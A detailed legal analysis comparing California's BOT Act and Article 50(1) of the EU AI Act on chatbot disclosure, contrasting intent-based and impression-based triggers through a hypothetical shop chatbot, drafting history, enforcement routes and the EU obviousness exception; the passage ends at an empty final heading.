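# Intent and impression in two chatbot disclosure laws: California's BOT Act and Article 50 of the EU AI Act

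## Two ways for a law to decide that someone was misled about a machine

Chatbot disclosure laws govern when people must be told that they are talking to software. California passed one in 2018, the Bolstering Online Transparency Act, or BOT Act. The European Union included a broader rule in Article 50 of its AI Act, the general regulation on artificial intelligence it adopted in 2024. Both laws address people mistaking a machine for a human, but they define a violation differently. California's law looks at what the person running the software meant to do, while the EU's looks at whether the software lets people know what it is, regardless of anyone's intent.

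Suppose that a customer opens the chat window on a furniture shop's website and asks whether a desk comes in oak. A chatbot using the name "Anna" replies that it does and that delivery takes about a week. The customer asks two more questions, gets sensible answers and orders the desk. All the answers about the desk were true, but the customer was never told that Anna is a program. A lawmaker who thinks that something went wrong has to decide what it was.

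### Four possible triggers

One objection is that somebody meant to mislead the customer. Perhaps the shop's manager chose a first name and photograph for the chatbot so that customers would think an employee was answering. A law based on this objection has intent as its trigger, the fact that must be present before anyone is liable. A court applying it considers only what the person behind the software intended, so an attempt that convinces nobody counts as much as one that works. A shop that never thought about the matter is not liable, however many customers it confuses.

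A lawmaker might instead make the law depend on whether the customer actually believed, wrongly, that she was chatting with a person. A court would then have to determine what that particular customer believed. The manager's motives would not matter, and neither would other customers' experiences, so if two customers saw the same chat window, one may have a claim and the other none.

The law treats an actual belief and a likely impression as different triggers, though ordinary speech hardly separates them. To judge the likely impression, a court asks what a typical customer would have thought, rather than what the actual customer thought, given the name, the picture, the style of the replies and the sort of people who use the site. It can find a violation before any customer has complained, and it can find none even when someone was honestly mistaken, if the mistake was unusual.

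Finally, a lawmaker may object simply that nobody told the customer she was talking to a program. This failure depends on what the chat window showed, so the customer need not have believed anything false. If the shop had a duty to tell her, it breached that duty even if she guessed from the first reply that Anna was a program.

All four are present in the worst cases, so they are easy to confuse with one another. With small changes to the story, some can be present without the others.

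| What happened | Someone meant to mislead | She believed Anna was human | A typical customer would believe it | Nobody told her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager picked the name and photo to suggest an employee, and it worked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The name came with the software and nobody at the shop thought about it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but this customer builds chatbots and recognised one at once | No | No | Yes | Yes |
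| The manager hoped to pass Anna off as a person, but the replies were hopelessly stilted | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A clear notice above the chat said "automated assistant", and she overlooked it | No | Yes | No | No |

The choice of trigger also determines what someone has to prove and what evidence they can use. Evidence of intent is inside the company, in messages, design notes and the instructions staff gave the software, and a regulator may never see it. Evidence of an actual belief comes from the customer, whose claim is easy to make and hard to contradict. A company also cannot know in advance what each customer will believe, so a law with this trigger gives it little to plan by. Anyone can judge the likely impression by looking at the chat window, and a company can test it before launch, although two fair-minded people may disagree. A failure to inform is the easiest to check, because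 someone only has to read the transcript and look for the notice, but a rule based on it also covers exchanges in which nobody was at risk of a mistake.

Under an intent-based standard, a person breaks the rule only if they mean to mislead. An impression-based standard depends on what a person would believe or notice, regardless of what anyone intended.

### The choice is older than AI

Courts and legislatures faced this choice long before there were chatbots. The common law, which English judges built up case by case and American states inherited, has long allowed people to sue for fraud if they can prove something about both the speaker's state of mind and their own. A leading case is *Derry v Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. A tramway company's prospectus told investors that the company had the right to run its trams by steam, but it needed the consent of a government board,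 which refused it for most of the line. An investor who had bought shares in reliance on the prospectus sued the directors. He lost because the directors had honestly believed the statement, even though it was false. The judges held that fraud requires a speaker who knows that the statement is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The speaker must also intend the other person to act on the statement, and the other person must do so.

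Consumer protection law usually doesn't require a regulator to show that the trader meant any harm or to have an actual customer testify. The main EU statute, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), requires neither. Under its Article 6, a trader's practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, even where each statement is correct. The practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. A false impression that makes no difference to the purchase is not enough, and arguably someone who wanted an oak desk and got one would have bought it even knowing that a program was selling it.

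American law has a counterpart to the average consumer in the reasonable person. California has two general statutes of this kind. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other statute prohibits false or misleading advertising. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a later bill on bots by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists both alongside the BOT Act. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a case about advertisements for sugared breakfast cereals, the California Supreme Court held that a practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, which is a looser test than the one for fraud in *Derry v Peek*. California already had this looser test when it wrote an intent test for bots in 2018, but it returned to the older, stricter one.

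The BOT Act adds to the duties that other laws impose, and Article 50(1) leaves EU consumer law unchanged. A shop that neither chatbot law covers may still be liable under these general rules for a misleading practice.

### The two laws

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the BOT Act in the California Legislature as *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018). The governor approved it on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. It forbids anyone to use a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving that person to bring about a sale or influence a vote. The central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, still had its original wording in September 2025. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would rewrite it to require bots to identify themselves whatever their purpose, but a committee held that bill back on 29 August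 2025.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people. Under the text in the European Commission's online copy, *Article 50*, providers must design such systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act shortly before that date changed a later paragraph of Article 50, on codes of practice, but not this one. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

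For detail, companies and regulators turn to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission approved their substance but postponed formal adoption, and with it the date from which they apply, until translations into all EU languages were ready. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in English and 22 other languages.

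The two laws use different tests because their legislatures were worried about different things. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recalls that the main fear in 2018 was that bots would deceptively influence commerce and politics. A law against that kind of deception can reasonably depend on intent. The EU is also concerned about fraud and manipulation, but the European Commission gives Article 50(1) the further purpose of helping people decide how far to trust a system's output and keeping them from relying on it too much. That harm can occur without any intent to deceive, since a customer may put too much faith in Anna's advice about desks even if the manager never thought about the name.

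The difference mattered less when chatbots were crude. Older ones mostly ran on decision trees and canned replies, so passing one off as a person took some work, and when people were fooled, somebody had probably intended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection claims that nobody could have mistaken these older chatbots for people, which is too strong, since the same committee describes the 2018 law as a measure against bots posing as humans. Today's chatbots produce fluent and personal replies by default, so a typical customer may take one for an employee without anyone having intended it. A law that depends on intent does not cover that case. The European Commission adds that people who know in general that chatbots exist may still not recognise one in conversation.

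### Why the labels are only approximate

It is convenient to call the BOT Act intent-based and Article 50(1) impression-based, but neither label fits exactly.

Article 50(1) uses the last of the four triggers, the mere failure to inform. The provider has a duty to inform from the outset, and no one has to show that any person, real or typical, formed a false belief. What a typical person would notice matters only for the exception, which lifts the duty when it would be obvious to that person that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission reads the provision as requiring the provider to assess and demonstrate that the exception applies.

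This order of questions matters in practice because an interaction can be unclear to an average person without misleading her. Suppose a typical customer of the furniture shop reads Anna's replies and cannot tell whether they come from a program or from a clerk with a list of stock phrases. She holds no false belief, so a claim that the shop misled her would be hard to make out. But it is not obvious to her that she is dealing with a machine, so the duty to inform still applies. The European Commission would confine the exception for obvious cases to those that leave the average person almost no doubt. On that reading, Article 50(1) requires a notice for everyone between mild suspicion and near-certainty, whereas a pure likely-to-mislead rule would protect only those whom the chat would lead to the wrong answer.

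The BOT Act departs from its label in another way. Intent is necessary for a violation but not sufficient, and the statute also contains what may be called a disclosure defence, under which a person who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable. A European provider has a duty to disclose, whereas disclosure protects someone running a bot in California from liability.

Both laws also have limits that can decide a case before intent or impression comes up. The BOT Act would not apply if Anna answered questions for a free advice service with nothing to sell and no vote to win, however much the manager wanted people to believe she was human. Under Article 50(1) the purpose of the chat is irrelevant, but the duty to build in the notice falls on the provider, the company that supplied the software. A shop that merely uses another company's ready-made chatbot does not have that duty,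 because it is a deployer, the AI Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under its own authority.

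## California's bot law, element by element

The BOT Act takes up four short sections of California's Business and Professions Code. Section 17940 defines its terms, section 17941 contains the prohibition and the disclosure defence, section 17942 deals with other laws and with platforms, and section 17943 sets the starting date. In the wording that the California Legislature enacted, someone breaks the law only if every item on this list is true:

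1. A person uses a bot, which is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person.
2. The bot communicates or interacts online with another person in California.
3. Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity.
4. The purpose of misleading them is to deceive them knowingly about the content of the communication.
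5. The purpose of that deception, in turn, is to bring about a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.
6. Whoever uses the bot has not disclosed, clearly and conspicuously, that it is one.

### Which bots, and where

"Person" includes companies, associations and government agencies as well as individuals, so the furniture shop itself can be liable for Anna. The law applies based on the customer's location, so it covers a shop in Nevada when it chats with someone in Sacramento. Eaves (2018), in *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*, interviewed Senator Hertzberg while the bill was pending. Hertzberg conceded that it would not reach beyond the state's borders, but he expected companies to follow it elsewhere too because California's market is so large.

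The definition of a bot leaves out accounts that people partly run themselves. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, an early 2019 article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (ABTL), gives the example of a customer-service account that asks a few automated questions and then hands over to an employee. Such an account might not count as a bot. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill partly for this reason. It believed that people, such as someone running 100 accounts as a full-time job, still wrote most of what fraudulent accounts posted, and that the definition would miss these accounts. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because an operator can also leave the writing to a language model.

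It is also unclear whether a chat window on a shop's website is an "account", a word that better suits a social media profile. Hertzberg told Eaves that he was not worried about bots that answer questions on web pages, since people knew what they were. But the law's definition of "online" covers any public-facing website or application, and the law firm Akin Gump, in *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), advised businesses to label the virtual assistants on their sites.

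The final text does not support ABTL's opposite conclusion that the law applies only on social media platforms with 10 million or more users and not on retail websites. The figure comes from the definition of an "online platform" as a site or application with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States for most of the past year. The definition of a bot does not use that term.

The term "online platform" matters only for the exemption in section 17942(c), under which the law imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms", including web hosts and internet service providers. The exemption changes little for a social network that merely carries other people's bots, because the prohibition applies only to someone who uses a bot. A network that runs its own bots could argue that the exemption covers those too. The wording is broad enough for that argument, but web hosts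 and internet providers carry other people's material, which suggests that the Legislature meant to exempt only that role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have seen the risk in 2025, when it explained that AB 410 would delete the exemption and require platforms to disclose the bots they use themselves.

### Three states of mind, each serving the next

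In section 17941(a), the phrases "for the purpose of" and "in order to" require that the intent to mislead about identity serve the deception about content, and that this deception serve the aim of a sale or vote. Suppose the manager hides that Anna is a program because he thinks customers find programs cold. Separately, the shop's product pages exaggerate how sturdy its desks are, and Anna repeats the exaggeration. The shop has misled its customers about both Anna and the desks, but the manager did not hide what Anna is in order to get the exaggeration across, so on a strict reading the section's requirements are not met.

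The law applies only to bots used to encourage a sale or influence a vote, and this requirement alone excludes many bots. ABTL gives the example of an automated Twitter account that posts alerts about California Highway Patrol activity.

Some of the frauds that Hertzberg described to Eaves also fit the final wording badly. The statute requires an intent to mislead "the other person", meaning the one with whom the bot communicates or interacts. Hertzberg spoke of companies that inflate their follower counts with bots to impress investors. Such a bot interacts with the company's account, but the investor it helps to deceive may never come across it.

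Summaries of the law often omit the requirement about content. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018), a law firm's note, describes a ban on bots that encourage a purchase or try to influence a vote without disclosing what they are, which leaves out both the content and the intent requirements. *No Bots About It* (Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks, 2018) describes restrictions on bots where a consumer cannot tell that no live person is there, which would make the BOT Act an impression-based law. The committee's 2025 synopsis mentions bots that pose as humans to make sales or influence elections, but not deception about content. These summaries are too broad to show what the law prohibits, though a business that relies on them will at worst label a bot unnecessarily.

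### How the limits entered the bill

The bill was much broader in the spring of 2018. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), which analyzes the text of 14 March, says the definition of "bot" covered software designed to behave so much like a person that a reasonable person could not tell it was artificial. The bill banned anyone from using such software with intent to mislead, on any subject, without clear disclosure. This early version therefore combined intent and impression. It also required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors to take reports of suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove them, and report regularly to the Attorney General.

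The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital civil liberties group, saw a flaw in this combination. If a reasonable person could not recognise a bot, it was hard to see how a platform could do so in three days. EFF expected platforms to label or remove real people's accounts as a precaution.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed the bill. The Judiciary Committee accepted that the definition might be too broad and that "intention of misleading" needed clarifying. In April, Hertzberg agreed to amendments that removed the reasonable-person test and defined a bot as any online account that was either automated or designed to mimic a person's account. Although the amendments were a response to complaints about breadth, they widened the definition in one respect, because an account that nobody would take for human could now count.

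The April amendments required the intent to concern the bot's artificial identity, and presumed that anyone who used a bot without disclosing it had that intent. A prosecutor would only have had to show that the bot was undisclosed, and the operator would then have had to explain why. In practice this came close to a general duty to label bots. EFF (2018) attacked the bill as such a duty in a letter of 21 May, objecting that it would restrict harmless poetry and satire bots.

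The 25 May text reversed the presumption. An operator who disclosed the bot would be presumed to have innocent intent, and failing to disclose it no longer counted against an operator. The Senate passed the bill five days later by 26 votes to 10, according to California Target Book's *SB 1001* (2018), a record of its progress.

Most of the law's current limits date from a single amendment on 21 June 2018, when the bill was in the Assembly. The amendment added the requirements that the bot's user intend to deceive people about the content of the communication and aim to prompt a sale or influence a vote. It also deleted the platforms' duties and made disclosure a complete defence. CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature but Not Without Opposition* (2018) reported the next day that Hertzberg acknowledged narrowing the bill.

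On 24 August the California Legislature rewrote the definition of a bot again. It dropped the words "designed to mimic" and the condition that the account be on an online platform, and added the "all or substantially all" test. The Assembly passed this version 64 to 14, and the Senate accepted it 32 to 7. EFF, which had worked with Hertzberg's office on the changes, called the result a victory.

| Text | What counted as a bot | Required state of mind | Effect of disclosure | Platforms |
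|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Software that a reasonable person could not recognise as artificial | Intention of misleading | No violation if clear and conspicuous | Must act on reports within 72 hours |
| April amendments | An account that is automated or mimics a person's | Intent to mislead about identity, presumed without disclosure | Removes the presumption | Same duty |
| 25 May | An account that mimics a person's | Intent to mislead about identity | Creates a presumption of no intent | Same duty |
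| 21 June | An automated account on an online platform that mimics a person's | Adds deception about content and the aim of a sale or vote | Complete defence | No duty |
| 24 August, as enacted | An automated account where a person does almost nothing | Same as June | Complete defence | No duty |

The older wording still causes confusion. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described "existing law" using the June 2018 definition of a bot, which the Legislature had replaced before it passed the bill.

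### Whether "content" includes identity

Suppose the manager did want customers to think Anna was an employee, in order to sell more desks, but everything Anna told them about the desks was true. Whether the shop broke the law depends on the meaning of "the content of the communication," which the statute does not define.

On a narrow reading, the content is what the message conveys about its subject, here the wood, the price and the delivery time. The customer was not misled about any of these, and the manager never meant her to be, so the shop is not liable. The structure of the sentence supports this reading, because it names the bot's identity and the content of the communication separately and makes misleading someone about identity a means of deceiving them about content. If identity were part of the content, anyone who meant to mislead about identity would also meet the requirement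 about content, and the second phrase would add almost nothing. Courts try to avoid readings that make words in a statute redundant.

The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The May text already required an intent to mislead about identity, and the Legislature added the words about content when it narrowed the bill.

On a broad reading, who is speaking is part of what a message conveys, so "Hi, I'm Anna from the sales team" is a false statement when a bot sends it. The best argument for this reading is the disclosure defence, which protects a shop that labels its bot. The label corrects a customer's false belief about Anna, but it doesn't correct a false delivery date that the bot has given. The defence would be strange if the law were aimed at false claims about goods or delivery.

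A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the law targets lies that are more believable because the bot seems human, and that the label corrects that impression while other laws deal with the lie. This is coherent, but it means the BOT Act adds little to existing law. A shop that knowingly lies about its desks to make a sale already breaks California's false advertising law, whether a person or a program tells the lie.

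Hertzberg's explanation supports both readings. He told Eaves that he did not want to control the content of what bots said, and only wanted the person hearing it to "know it comes from a computer". That separates content from identity, as the narrow reading does. But the fraud he described was creating the false impression of "talking to a friend down the street", which involves no lie about a product. Courts usually give little weight to one legislator's account of a bill.

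The two readings lead to different results less often than the example suggests, because a bot posing as a human tends to make false statements. If Anna writes that she has the same desk at home and has never regretted it, that gives the customer a false reason to buy. On either reading, a shop that scripted the line would have planned to deceive the customer about content. The results differ when the bot gives only accurate product facts and nothing but its name and photograph suggests a person.

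The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, so a shop whose chatbot answers truthfully would have a serious defence. But the broad reading is closer to the law's purpose. The question appears to be open, since the Assembly committee's 2025 summary of existing law repeats the phrase about content without citing any court decision on its meaning.

### Proving intent without a confession

Managers seldom write down that they want to deceive customers, so a court would normally have to infer intent from the circumstances, as it does in fraud cases. A human first name is weak evidence, because software companies supply such names by default and people also name machines that nobody mistakes for humans. A photograph of a smiling employee and the title "sales adviser" are harder to explain innocently, because they serve little purpose unless the customer takes the bot for a member of staff.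 Pauses that imitate typing fall in between, since a designer might add them just to make the replies easier to follow.

Internal records can show much more. Suppose the shop tested the chat with and without a notice that Anna was automated, found that it sold more desks without the notice, and kept that version. A court could reasonably conclude that the managers intended to confuse customers, because they knew what the notice did and left it out to increase sales. This is not strict proof, since the managers could have foreseen the confusion without aiming at it.

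Written instructions to the software can be very strong evidence of an intent to mislead. If they tell Anna to answer "I work in the Fresno showroom" whenever a customer asks whether she is a bot, that intent is almost the only explanation. Instructions to answer the question truthfully would help the shop, even if it had never put up a notice. Complaints also matter, because a manager who has read twenty messages from customers who thought Anna was a person can no longer claim that it never occurred to him that customers might be misled, though he can still claim that he did not want them to be.

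All of this evidence concerns Anna's identity and the aim of making a sale. On the narrow reading of "content", a prosecutor must also prove that the shop knew its statements about the desks were false. That proof would have to come from supplier emails, product tests or delivery records. The prosecutor must then show that the shop disguised Anna so that customers would believe those statements. Under the April presumption, the prosecutor would not have needed the proof about identity, but the final law has no equivalent.

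### What disclosure does

The disclosure defence, in the last sentence of section 17941(a), applies even when intent to deceive is proved. If the manager hoped that customers would overlook the notice and take Anna for a colleague, the shop is still not liable under the BOT Act as long as the notice met the Act's standard. Because disclosure is a defence, the shop would normally have to prove it.

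The notice must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" the people with whom the bot interacts. This test is objective, even though the law as a whole is based on intent. A court would look at the notice and the people likely to see it. The shop would therefore keep its defence even if one customer failed to read the notice, but a manager's sincere belief that a line in the terms of service was sufficient would not be a defence.

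Akin Gump points out that the statute does not define "clear and conspicuous", and the firm refers businesses to other guidance, including that of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The March bill required a written notice to stand out from the surrounding text, for example through larger type or a contrasting colour. A spoken notice had to come at the beginning, and a video had to show the notice for at least four seconds. The words "is a bot" or "is auto-generated" were sufficient. The Legislature deleted these rules in June, including the wording that businesses could have safely used.

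ABTL expects that the word "bot" in an account's name or biography will probably be enough. Hertzberg had set an example with a Twitter account of his own, whose biography read "I AM A BOT." Less explicit labels on a shop's chat window are harder to judge. "Virtual assistant" tells many people that they are dealing with software, but it is also a job title for remote office workers. "Anna, your digital helper" is vaguer still. The statute also does not specify when the notice must appear, though one that appears after the customer has paid is hardly designed to inform her.

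Many shops buy their chatbots from another company. Because the prohibition applies to whoever uses the bot, Akin Gump advised businesses to make sure that bots run by their suppliers also carry the notice. If a supplier omitted the notice, that would not by itself show that the shop intended to mislead anyone, but the shop would not have the defence if other evidence of intent turned up.

### Who can enforce the law

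Section 17941 makes the conduct unlawful but provides no penalty and does not say who can sue. Consumers Union complained about this before the bill passed. ABTL concludes that a customer probably could not sue directly under the section. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), a Labor Code case, the California Supreme Court held that a statute gives private people a right to sue only if the Legislature showed that it intended one. ABTL finds no sign of that intent in the BOT Act's text or history. The only clue about enforcement was an Assembly committee's estimate that investigations and prosecutions would cost the state Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, less than one full-time lawyer costs a year.

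The usual way to enforce the BOT Act is through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL bans unlawful business practices, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another law, even one that creates no private right to sue, as the California Supreme Court held in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998). The Senate Judiciary Committee lists who can bring a UCL case: the Attorney General, district attorneys, certain county and city lawyers, and any person who has suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice. A court can order the business to stop the practice and return what it took.

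Only public lawyers can obtain civil penalties, which the UCL and the false advertising law each cap at $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a false advertising case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made their false statements. If a court counted chats with Anna the same way, the shop could face penalties of up to $25 million for 10,000 customers.

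A customer can also sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation. ABTL argues that almost any breach of the BOT Act would support such a claim if the customer shows that she justifiably relied on the false statement. She would also need to show a loss.

These routes suit the law's sales provisions much better than its election provisions. A voter misled by a bot has usually lost no money or property, and ABTL doubts that such a voter could prove reliance or damages. The Attorney General does not need to show a loss, but the UCL's ban on unlawful practices applies to business practices, and volunteers who run bots for a candidate could object that they are not a business.

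In 2025 the Assembly committee proposed amending the statute to give the Attorney General and local prosecutors express enforcement authority and to add civil penalties. The committee cited no case under the 2018 law in explaining the need for these changes, though such an explanation would not necessarily mention one.

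## Article 50 of the EU AI Act, element by element

To win a case under the BOT Act, a California prosecutor has to prove what the furniture shop's manager wanted customers to believe, whereas a European regulator can start by examining the chat window. Article 50(1) requires the provider, the company that puts Anna on the market under its own name, to build the chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty applies if four conditions hold: Anna is an AI system, its purpose is to interact, the interaction is direct, and it takes place with natural persons (human beings). The two exceptions are for interactions that are obviously with AI and for law enforcement.

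If neither exception applies, a missing notice is a breach, whatever anyone believed or intended. Article 50(1) covers systems intended to interact directly with people, but "intended" here refers to the system's purpose. A company that builds a shop chatbot would find it hard to deny that the chatbot is meant to interact with customers.

A provider owes the duty even if it gives the chatbot away or has no office in the EU. The duty covers a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the Union, although the European Commission would not apply it merely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there. Much of the AI Act does not apply to open-source systems, but Article 50 does, as DIHK's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly* (2026), a page from the German chambers of commerce, points out. The duty does not apply to someone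 who publishes only an open-source component for others to build into a chatbot.

### Which systems the duty covers

The European Commission excludes simple automated replies that involve no AI, such as out-of-office emails and quick answers that follow fixed rules. If the furniture shop's Anna runs on a decision tree with canned replies, Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply, even if the shop has added a photograph and an invented life story. The BOT Act defines a bot by how little a person does, whatever the technology, so the same program could be a bot in California. This gap matters less than it might, because such programs seldom convince anyone for long and the UCPD still covers a trader who uses one to mislead consumers.

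To interact, a system must be able to respond to what a person says or does in a two-way exchange. The exchange can take place through text, speech or movement, and the system may start it. An access gate that recognises faces does not interact, because it only collects data. The European Commission accepts that one prompt followed by one reply can be an interaction, but it treats route planners that give a single answer as outside the duty. Perhaps they are not conversational enough, but a traveller who types a question and gets a fluent paragraph back may not see how this differs from a conversation.

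The interaction is direct if the system itself communicates with the person. When a shop employee asks an AI tool for a draft and then writes to the customer, the customer is not interacting with the tool. The provider's duty still applies if an employee could have stepped in but did not.

"Natural persons" include professionals as well as consumers. The duty does not cover software that only exchanges data with other software, as long as nobody intends the results to reach a person. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings on someone's behalf, when they can interact with people. The AI Act as a whole does not apply to systems that researchers put into service solely for scientific research.

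### The obviousness exception, step by step

A provider that omits the notice on the grounds that people can obviously tell they are dealing with an AI has to show that this is so. California's bill, as it stood in April 2018, put a similar burden on operators by presuming intent when a disclosure was missing. An operator would have had to explain its own motives, whereas a provider under Article 50 has to explain how the interaction looks to other people.

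The imagined person comes from EU consumer law. The Court of Justice set out the formula in *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about whether the words "six-grain" on a pack of German eggs misled buyers. It held that national courts can usually decide what an average consumer would expect, though they may order a survey or an expert opinion if they find this difficult. A provider has to make a similar estimate before launching a product, and the European Commission explains how.

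The provider first works out who will encounter the system, including its intended users and anyone else the provider can reasonably foresee. A company might design Anna for interior designers who order in bulk, but if the chat window is on a public website, the audience is the general public.

It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect the average member of that audience is. The expected level is higher for a professional or specialised audience and lower if the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. The provider must also consider how familiar the audience is with digital tools and AI, as well as social, cultural and linguistic factors.

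Finally, the provider asks whether it would be obvious to this average member that they are dealing directly with AI. Visible mechanical parts make this more likely with a robot, while a close imitation of a living thing makes it less likely. With a chat or a voice, it depends on features such as the style of writing or speech, the tone of voice, the profile picture and how personal the replies can be. A human photograph beside the chat therefore weakens the provider's case that the AI is obvious, whether or not anyone chose the photograph to mislead. The European Commission says this person must have "almost no doubt", and it does not count a general awareness that chatbots exist towards meeting that standard.

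### The average user and the most vulnerable one

These steps leave unclear how vulnerable people affect whether the exception applies. Suppose 100 people use Anna. Ninety recognise at once that it is software, while ten, mostly children and elderly customers, do not. If the ten only lower the average, the average member of the group may still recognise it. But the European Commission also writes that the exception "cannot be relied upon" where a system is open to a public that includes vulnerable people for whom the interaction is less obvious. Under that passage, the ten rule out the exception even if the average member would recognise the software.

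The passage is better read as saying that the presence of vulnerable users rules out the exception only when they would find the AI harder to recognise than others do. Their presence cannot always rule it out, because the same guidelines treat AI built into home appliances as obvious if it only helps with the appliance, and children and elderly people live in homes too. Vulnerable users will nearly always find it harder than others do to recognise that a chatbot that writes fluently is AI.

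It is doubtful whether the AI Act itself goes this far. Under Recital 132, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should consider people's age or disability when they implement the duty, which most naturally refers to how they write and display the notice. This applies only to vulnerable groups with which the system is intended to interact. The European Commission also applies the idea to the exception, and to groups that are merely likely to interact with the system.

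A provider could add that EU consumer law deals with vulnerable people separately. Under Article 5(3) of the UCPD, a court takes the viewpoint of a vulnerable group only if a practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could have foreseen this. A critic could reply that Article 50(1) requires providers to consider the circumstances and context of use, which include who is likely to be there. The provider seems to have the better argument on the wording. For example, an observant adult who downloads an app advertised everywhere as an AI writing tool knows what it is, even though a child can download it too.

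Few providers will want to argue the point in court, because a one-sentence disclosure above the chat would end the dispute. Relying on the test is also risky because it is abstract. The guidelines do not specify what share of users must recognise the AI or how a provider should measure this. Companies that have to mark AI-generated content can sign a code of practice and use it to demonstrate compliance, but the code does not cover Article 50(1). For that duty, the European Commission lets providers choose their own measures in light of the guidelines.

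### Obvious and not obvious

The European Commission gives a code assistant available only to professional developers as an example of a system that needs no notice, because developers can easily tell that software generates its suggestions. If the company opened the same assistant to anyone learning to program, including schoolchildren, it would have to assess whether this wider audience could tell as easily, and it could lose the exception.

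A computer-controlled character in a single-player video game also needs no notice, because the game itself makes clear that no other person can take part. The provider cannot rely on the players' expertise, since they may be mostly children. The European Commission adds the condition that the character's AI nature must be obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. If the studio adds an online mode in which other players can control characters, the same dialogue could come from a person, and this reasoning no longer applies.

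It is not obvious that a helpdesk chatbot is an AI. The European Commission describes users who ask questions and may think a person wrote the replies. People do answer questions at helpdesks, so the setting does not rule out a human as the single-player game does, and the public that uses them has no special training. Anna is a chatbot of this kind. A shop that renamed it "DeskBot" and used a drawing of a robot could better argue that the AI is obvious, but customers might still wonder whether an employee takes over after the greeting.

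The robotic pet on the list looks very much like the real animal and imitates the way pets behave with people. The duty applies even though nobody would mistake it for a human, because Article 50(1) is about whether people know they are interacting with AI, and someone who thinks the robot is a real dog does not know that. The owner presumably knows from the packaging that it is a robot, but a visiting grandchild who hasn't read it might not. A toy with visible joints and a whirring motor would be much easier to recognise as a machine. The BOT Act would not cover the robotic pet, because it is not an online account.

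### Lifelike machines and a public that is used to them

As chatbots become more lifelike, the exception for obvious AI covers fewer of them, because fewer leave the average person with almost no doubt that they are talking to AI. The European Commission cites chatbots' growing realism as part of the background to the rules. Growing experience with chatbots might instead widen the exception. People who meet automated chats every week may come to assume that every chat window is automated, and a provider could then argue that the AI was obvious before the first reply.

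The European Commission rules out this argument by refusing to count general awareness. Its reasoning is sound, since people can know that chatbots exist without recognising one when they talk to it. It is less convincing if people know that nearly all shop chats are automated. The code assistant qualifies partly because developers do not expect to reach a human, and ordinary shoppers may one day not expect to either.

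A stronger reason for keeping the exception narrow is that notices change what people can infer from a chat without one. Suppose software answers 900 of 1,000 shop chats and people answer the other 100. Without notices, a customer who knows these figures should put the chance of reaching a human at 10%. If 855 of the 900 automated chats carry a notice, 145 chats remain unlabelled. People answer 100 of those, so the chance of a human behind an unlabelled chat is about 69%. The more providers comply with Article 50(1), the more reasonable it becomes to take an unlabelled chatbot for a person.

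### The exception for law enforcement

Article 50(1) also does not apply to systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The European Commission mentions an undercover AI agent, which is useful only if suspects take it for a person. The exception therefore permits deliberate deception, even though a shop that misleads customers by accident is still in breach.

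The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of use but need not name a particular system. Public bodies other than the police can also rely on the exception. If an authority uses the same system for investigations and ordinary enquiries, the exception covers only the investigations.

The exception also does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes. A police chatbot that takes reports of stolen bicycles must identify itself as AI, and so must a bank's automated hotline for reporting fraud. Hiding the AI from people who report crimes would do little for an investigation, since they are not suspects.

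### What counts as telling people

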